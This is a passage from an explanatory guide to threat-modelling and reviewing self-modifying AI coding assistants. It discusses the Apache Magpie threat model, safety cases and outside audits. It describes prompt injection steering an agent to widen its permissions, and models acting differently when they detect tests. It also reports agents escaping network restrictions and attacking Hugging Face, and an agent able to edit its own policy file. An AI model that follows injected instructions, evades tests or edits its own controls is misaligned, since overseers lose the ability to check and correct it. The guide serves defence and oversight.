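|---|---|---|---|
| Filters on outsiders' text | Catch some attacks | No help | No help |
| Source labels | Show which evidence to distrust | Help to trace the mistake | Little help |
| Repeating the failure | Exposes many false causes | Exposes many false causes | Helps if the assistant doesn't run the test |
| Tests of the changed copy | Catch flaws that the tasks reveal | Catch flaws that the tasks reveal | Weaker if the model can recognise a test |
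| Engineer's review | Depends on time and evidence | Depends on time and evidence | Weaker if the explanation is misleading |
| Read-only tests and logs | Prevent direct edits | Prevent direct edits | Prevent direct edits |
| No automatic gain in permissions | Limits the damage | Limits the damage | Limits the damage |
| Saved versions and a complete change record | Allow recovery | Allow recovery | Allow recovery |

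The controls in the last three rows work whatever the cause because they restrict what a change can do or make it reversible. They still depend on sound software. A model that can break out of its sandbox may reach the logs, whether or not an attacker instructed it to.

Tests are less reliable when the system itself is the source of the problem, because a model may behave differently if it can tell it is being tested. The company can make tests harder to recognise by drawing some tasks from real customers' work, with their permission and with private data removed, and by running them in the same harness, with the same permissions, as live tasks. It can also compare the changed assistant's behaviour in tests with its behaviour during the limited release. A large difference would be a reason to withdraw the version, even before anyone knows whether an attacker, an error or the model caused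 the difference.

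## Reviewing the threat model and keeping it current

A threat model describes a system on one date, and a self-modifying system may be different by the next day. Someone has to check the threat model against the system when the analysts finish writing it, and again as the system changes. The reviewer should not be one of those analysts, because they will tend to overlook the same parts again.

### What a reviewer checks

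The diagram is the easiest part to check. For the nightly coding assistant, a reviewer could collect a week of network connections from the firewall and a week of file accesses from the operating system, then look for each one in the diagram. Any that are missing, such as accesses to a shared folder that a new skill created, are gaps in the diagram. A connection that is in the diagram but not in the logs also needs an explanation, because it may belong to a control that has stopped running.

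The reviewer then takes a few recent diagnoses and traces each statement back to a record, and each record to whoever wrote it. "The logs" is too vague an answer, because one log may hold the harness's own exit codes, a customer's words and an error message from a third-party package, which deserve different degrees of trust. If nobody can name the source of an input, the threat model should list it as coming from an outsider.

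The reviewer should test who can alter each control. The reviewer first finds out which accounts can write to the control's program, its settings and the data it reads. Then, in a disposable copy of the system, the reviewer tries to change all three from the assistant's account. Reading the permission settings is not enough, because a rule that blocks one way of writing to a file may leave another open.

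The reviewer also asks what evidence supports each claim in the threat model and which version of the assistant the evidence came from. A test that passed on version 12 is weak evidence about version 40 if the assistant could have edited anything the test relied on.

### Testable and untestable claims

"The assistant cannot alter the log of its own commands" is a testable claim. A tester can log in as the assistant and try to edit the log, delete it, and rename the folder that holds it. If any attempt succeeds, the claim is false. A program can repeat the attempts after every commit.

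The claim "The assistant only proposes safe changes" can't be tested, because it doesn't define "safe" and because no number of harmless proposals can show that the next one will be harmless. The reviewer should ask for a claim about what happens to an unsafe proposal, such as "no change to certificate checking takes effect until an engineer approves it". A tester can submit such a change in ten different wordings and see whether any of them takes effect without approval.

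Claims about people are testable too, but only as rates. To find out whether engineers notice harmful patches, the company could plant some in the morning queue, with a separate block that stops them from taking effect. If the engineers catch all $n$ of them, the company can be 95% confident that they miss fewer than

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}$$

of such patches. That is 14% for 20 planted patches and 1.5% for 200. The estimate assumes that the planted patches are as hard to spot as real ones, which an attacker would try to make false.

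Developers can also use models as testers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes teams of the company's strongest models trying to reach the live internet from its training systems, or to contact agents they should be isolated from. Such a test can cause an incident if the containment fails. On 16 October 2026, three US agencies published ten voluntary practices that address this risk. According to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*, the agencies advise using AI systems as attackers only where out-of-scope actions could not harm critical systems.

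### The Apache Magpie threat model

Readers can compare these criteria with the public threat model of Apache Magpie (2026). Magpie is a set of skills and tools that open-source maintainers run on their own computers, inside an agent such as Claude Code. The agent sorts security reports, reviews proposed code and helps prepare releases. The threat model covers this use and Magpie's own testing and release process. It excludes the model suppliers' infrastructure, flaws in the sandbox software that Magpie relies on, and an operating mode that would merge code without a person, which Magpie's maintainers have deliberately not built.

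The document follows a 19-section rubric from Alpha-Omega, which includes a list of open questions and a header that ties the threat model to one version of the code. An older STRIDE analysis of the security skills is kept as an appendix. The maintainers claim 36 properties for Magpie and give the conditions under which each one holds and the symptom of a violation. For example, they claim that every state-changing action waits for the user's confirmation, and the symptom of a violation is a change without a prompt. These details make most of the claims testable. The maintainers also list 17 things that Magpie does not provide, including any guarantee that the language model will follow a skill.

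Every claim carries one of four labels:

| Label | Meaning | Claims with this label | Can it justify closing a security report? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documented | A file written by the maintainers states it | 27 properties, 17 disclaimers | Yes |
| Maintainer | A member of the project's management committee confirmed it on the record | 9 properties | Yes |
| Assumption | A cautious default that nobody has confirmed | None | No |
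| Inferred | Someone read it from the code, or from the absence of a feature | None | No |

The last two labels are empty because a committee member answered eleven open questions in November 2026, checking each answer against the code. Some answers narrowed the claims. For example, the rule that tools send passwords only over verified connections, and never forward them when a site redirects to another, now applies to eight named tools and is a target for the rest.

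The labels record who stands behind a claim, not whether it is true. One documented property is that a project's custom settings cannot weaken Magpie's safety rules. The maintainers acknowledge that the language model applies this rule as it reads the settings and that no code enforces it, so a reviewer would accept the label but reject the property as a control.

The threat model has three open issues. The project has temporarily stopped requiring a second person to approve changes to its main code, so the threat model still lists unreviewed changes as a threat. The maintainers have yet to extend two rules to every tool: the rule on passwords and the rule about trusting stored markers only when a collaborator wrote them. They also have to decide what to do about outside models that review code for Magpie, some of which can read files outside the folder they receive.

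The document does not cover agents that change their own skills. The closest entry is an adversary called the "steered agent", a model that has read an outsider's text and tries to follow the instructions in it, including by widening its own permissions. Two of the claimed properties limit what such an agent could alter. Code that runs outside the sandbox may come only from places the agent cannot write to, and one tool that performs approved operations takes its policy only from a file that the user has copied to a protected folder. A team that added a nightly self-modification loop to Magpie could reuse both properties, but it would have to extend the analysis to the loop's diagnosis, evaluation and commit steps.

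Even a careful threat model can stop matching the system it describes. The STRIDE appendix gives a total of fifteen security skills, but its tables list only fourteen. Either the total is wrong or one skill has no analysis, and a reviewer could find out which in a few minutes by comparing the tables with the installed files.

### How many threats an analysis misses

*A Descriptive Study of Microsoft's Threat Modeling Technique* (Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, 2015) compared the threats that 57 master's students found using STRIDE with a reference analysis. Most of the reported threats were valid, but the students missed more than half of those in the reference. Experienced analysts might do better, and the study used ordinary software, but the result is still a reason to doubt that a long, accurate list of threats is complete. A reviewer who only reads the list can find invalid threats but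 won't notice which ones are missing.

A backtest checks the threat model against past problems to find missing entries. The Magpie team collected about 40 old bug reports, code changes and scanner alerts, and used the draft model to decide how to handle each one. Three claims in the draft would have led the team to dismiss problems it had fixed. In one of those problems, the agent could edit the policy file that limits its own operations. The draft disclaimed some of the tool's limits as weak, but the wording was so broad that it also covered the policy file. The team narrowed all three claims, narrowed two more after further review, and added five properties for old problems that no existing claim covered.

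After these corrections, the threat model no longer ruled out any of the fixed problems. This is limited evidence that it works, because the team had adjusted it to fit the same 40 items. A self-modifying system's score has the same weakness if the system tuned its harness on the tasks being scored. Problems found after November 2026 will be a fairer test. A backtest can also only cover the project's history, and a new coding assistant may have no history of attacks on its improvement loop. Its developers could instead use published attacks, such as the poisoned benchmark or the false complaint, and check that the threat model lists a working control for each.

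### Changes that reopen the review

Some self-made changes alter what the analysts assumed, so they should reopen the review before they take effect.

| Change | Example for the coding assistant | What to review again |
|---|---|---|
| New input source | Diagnosis starts to read a public forum | Who can write to the source, and how the harness labels it |
| New tool | A skill adds a package installer | What the tool can reach, alone and with existing tools |
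| New permission | The nightly job gains access to a shared folder | The diagram and every flow through the folder |
| New evaluator | Different standard tasks replace the old ones | Every claim that rests on test scores |
| New model | The supplier releases an upgrade | Every test of the assistant's behaviour, and whether the evaluation is still sound |
| Broken assumption | Engineers approve patches without opening them | Every entry that relies on the assumption |

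A program outside the assistant can detect most of the first five by comparing the system's settings before and after each proposed commit. The company can schedule the review of a supplier's upgrade, but it should also check which model answers each request, because a supplier may change a model without changing its name.

When a system changes its model, the change can also affect other systems. Irregular's coding agent replaced the model that both it and an application used, and Irregular points out that the altered behaviour affected every service that shared the model. The owners of those services would also have to review their threat models, but they may not know that the model has changed.

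Broken assumptions are the hardest review trigger to notice because no file changes. Magpie's appendix assumes that the maintainer who reviews the agent's work is competent and acts in good faith, and warns that a maintainer who approves everything would turn the supervised mode into the excluded unsupervised mode. It requires a new audit if the assumption fails, but gives no measure of when it has failed. The coding assistant's company could record how long each patch stays open on an engineer's screen and reopen the review if the typical time falls below two minutes. Magpie's maintainers also made a quarterly red-team exercise a trigger, but the appendix lists it as not yet scheduled. Each trigger needs a date or a measurement, and a person responsible for acting on it.

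While a review is open, the assistant should keep running the last version that passed review. If that version is also in doubt, the company has to stop the loop. The US agencies recommend that, before any agent restarts, operators confirm the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown mechanism work.

### Reviewing every change or each class of change

A company could reopen the threat model for every change, or sort changes into classes and reopen it only for risky ones. If the assistant makes six proposals a night and each takes ten minutes to review, reviewing them all takes seven hours a week. If only two of the six belong to a risky class, reviewing just those takes two hours and twenty minutes a week, so the engineers can spend longer on each.

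HarnessX's failure, in which a series of similar reminders eventually cut an agent's compliance with company rules, looks like an argument for reviewing everything. Each reminder belonged to a class that most teams would call low risk. But a critic had in fact reviewed every one of those edits and still approved the last. The harm came from how the edits interacted, which a review of one edit at a time is badly placed to find. With $n$ edits to the same part of a system, there are

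$$\frac{n(n-1)}{2}$$

pairs that might conflict: one pair for two edits, 15 for six and 45 for ten.

Review by class is the better choice if the company adds a limit on accumulation. The harness would count the accepted changes to each part since a person last reviewed it. After three, say, it would hold further changes to that part until an engineer had read the accepted ones together and compared the result with the last reviewed version. In HarnessX, this limit would have triggered a review when compliance had just reached 100%, so the engineer would have had no falling scores to go on and would have had to notice that three reminders in a row were treating a symptom.

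The right limit on unreviewed changes is a guess until somebody tests it. A low limit saves little work compared with reviewing everything, while a high one lets interactions between unreviewed changes build up. Every change to tests, logs, permissions or approval rules should be reviewed.

### Amendments that the system suggests

A self-modifying system is well placed to notice that its threat model is out of date. The coding assistant could report that a new skill reads a folder missing from the diagram, or that a control listed in the threat model no longer matches any running program. It could check for these mismatches every night, more often than an engineer would.

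The assistant should not approve its own amendments to the threat model, because the threat model determines which of its changes an engineer must review. If it could reclassify complaints from paying customers as trusted without anyone else's approval, the rule against changing security settings on outsiders' evidence would no longer apply to those complaints. An attacker could then buy a subscription and get a false explanation past the rule, even though the rule was still in the document and worked as written.

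Magpie includes skills that an agent uses to draft and update security models for other projects, and its maintainers analysed this risk in detail. In one threat they describe, someone whose report the project rejected plants a comment claiming that the team agreed the behaviour was intended. If the agent adds this to the list of known non-findings, the project will dismiss similar reports in future before considering anything else. The maintainers require each entry on the list to cite a claim that already exists in the model, never a statement by an outsider.

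They also require a regression test for every amendment. Let $R$ be the set of past reports that the project fixed, and $d_m(r)$ the decision that model $m$ gives for report $r$. The project may adopt an amended model $m'$ only if

$$d_{m'}(r) \neq \text{dismiss} \quad \text{for every } r \in R.$$

If an amendment fails, the agent may narrow the amendment's claims but never broaden them. The test does not protect against types of flaw that are absent from $R$, so a person has to read even an amendment that passes, because it could still excuse a new type of flaw. Magpie's labels help because a claim that an agent has only inferred stays marked as unconfirmed and cannot justify dismissing a report.

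The company could let the assistant add new threats to the list at once, labelled "inferred", since adding a threat removes no protection. An engineer would have to approve deleting a threat, trusting a source or marking a control as sufficient. Someone would have to clear out weak suggestions from time to time, or the list would become too long to read.

### Safety cases and outside reviewers

A company could carry out all the reviews described so far using only its own staff. Some developers and researchers want the argument for a system's safety in a form that other people can challenge. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from safety-critical industries, and *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed it for developers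 of the most capable AI models. A safety case has to go beyond a threat model's list of what could go wrong and argue that the remaining risk is acceptable.

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI proposed that developers complete structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. The proposal followed an attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and a further escape from the company's internet restrictions. The documentation would cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the developer contains and monitors the model. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* treats full safety cases as an aspiration, because new abilities make it harder to argue that AI models are safe than to argue the same for aircraft or nuclear plants.

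The review procedure is the part most useful for a self-modification loop. Bu Shuqing, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a report for the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes these steps:

1. The training team writes the safety case.
2. Another employee writes a dissent report that looks for holes in the argument and gives a separate estimate of the risk, and the training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the heads of research and safety, review the case. Any one of them can veto the run.
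4. Internal oversight bodies can read the case, and auditors get enough access to verify it.
5. If a new problem might invalidate the case, such as a newly discovered security flaw, the company carries out a plan to pause every affected run.

The dissent report gives somebody the job of disagreeing. SICA's review committee had nobody in that role when it approved unsafe instructions. Under the fifth step, a broken assumption immediately triggers a review. But the executives who hold the vetoes work for a company that loses time and money when a run stops, so the independence of the process depends mainly on the auditors.

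The proposal covers only reinforcement learning. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that it leaves out deployment, both inside and outside the company. It would therefore not apply to the coding assistant, which rewrites its prompts and skills after deployment and never changes its weights. By 18 November, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved to the next stage. Reviews between stages suit a model that people train and then release. The coding assistant produces a new version every night, so evidence about one version's behaviour would be out of date by morning. A safety case for it would have to rest on limits that no automatic change can remove.

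In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz doubts that the proposal would be enough but thinks full implementation would be far better than current practice. The US agencies go further on independence, recommending that organisations work with external auditors and evaluators on their controls, monitoring and incident detection. Their guidance is voluntary and concerns actions that neither the operator nor an adversary instructed. A company that investigated only such actions could waste time establishing the cause first, because a harmful change that began with a false complaint can look identical to one the system made unprompted.

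### Which configurations need stronger safeguards

Outside reviewers also need to know which systems to look at first. The Institute for Security and Technology, an American non-profit, has started the *Recursive Self Improvement Initiative* with an initial grant of $875,000 to study recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to produce more capable ones. When it announced the programme, the institute said there were no agreed signals for when self-improvement should lead to closer monitoring. The programme aims to identify risk thresholds and to develop ways of monitoring systems that can modify their own behaviour and of escalating concerns about them. In *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, the first article in the series, Jackson discusses how to distinguish these systems from routine AI development and which configurations call for stronger safeguards.

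A threshold based only on ability would miss much of the danger in the attacks on coding agents. Learning to skip certificate checks makes the nightly assistant less safe for every customer without making it much more capable. Thresholds should also depend on how the loop works: whether the system can edit its own evaluator, whether changes take effect without a person, how many users one change reaches, and whether the company can reverse it. By those measures, an assistant of modest ability that rewrites its own tests and updates 2,000 customers overnight needs closer review than a stronger model whose changes all wait for a person's approval.
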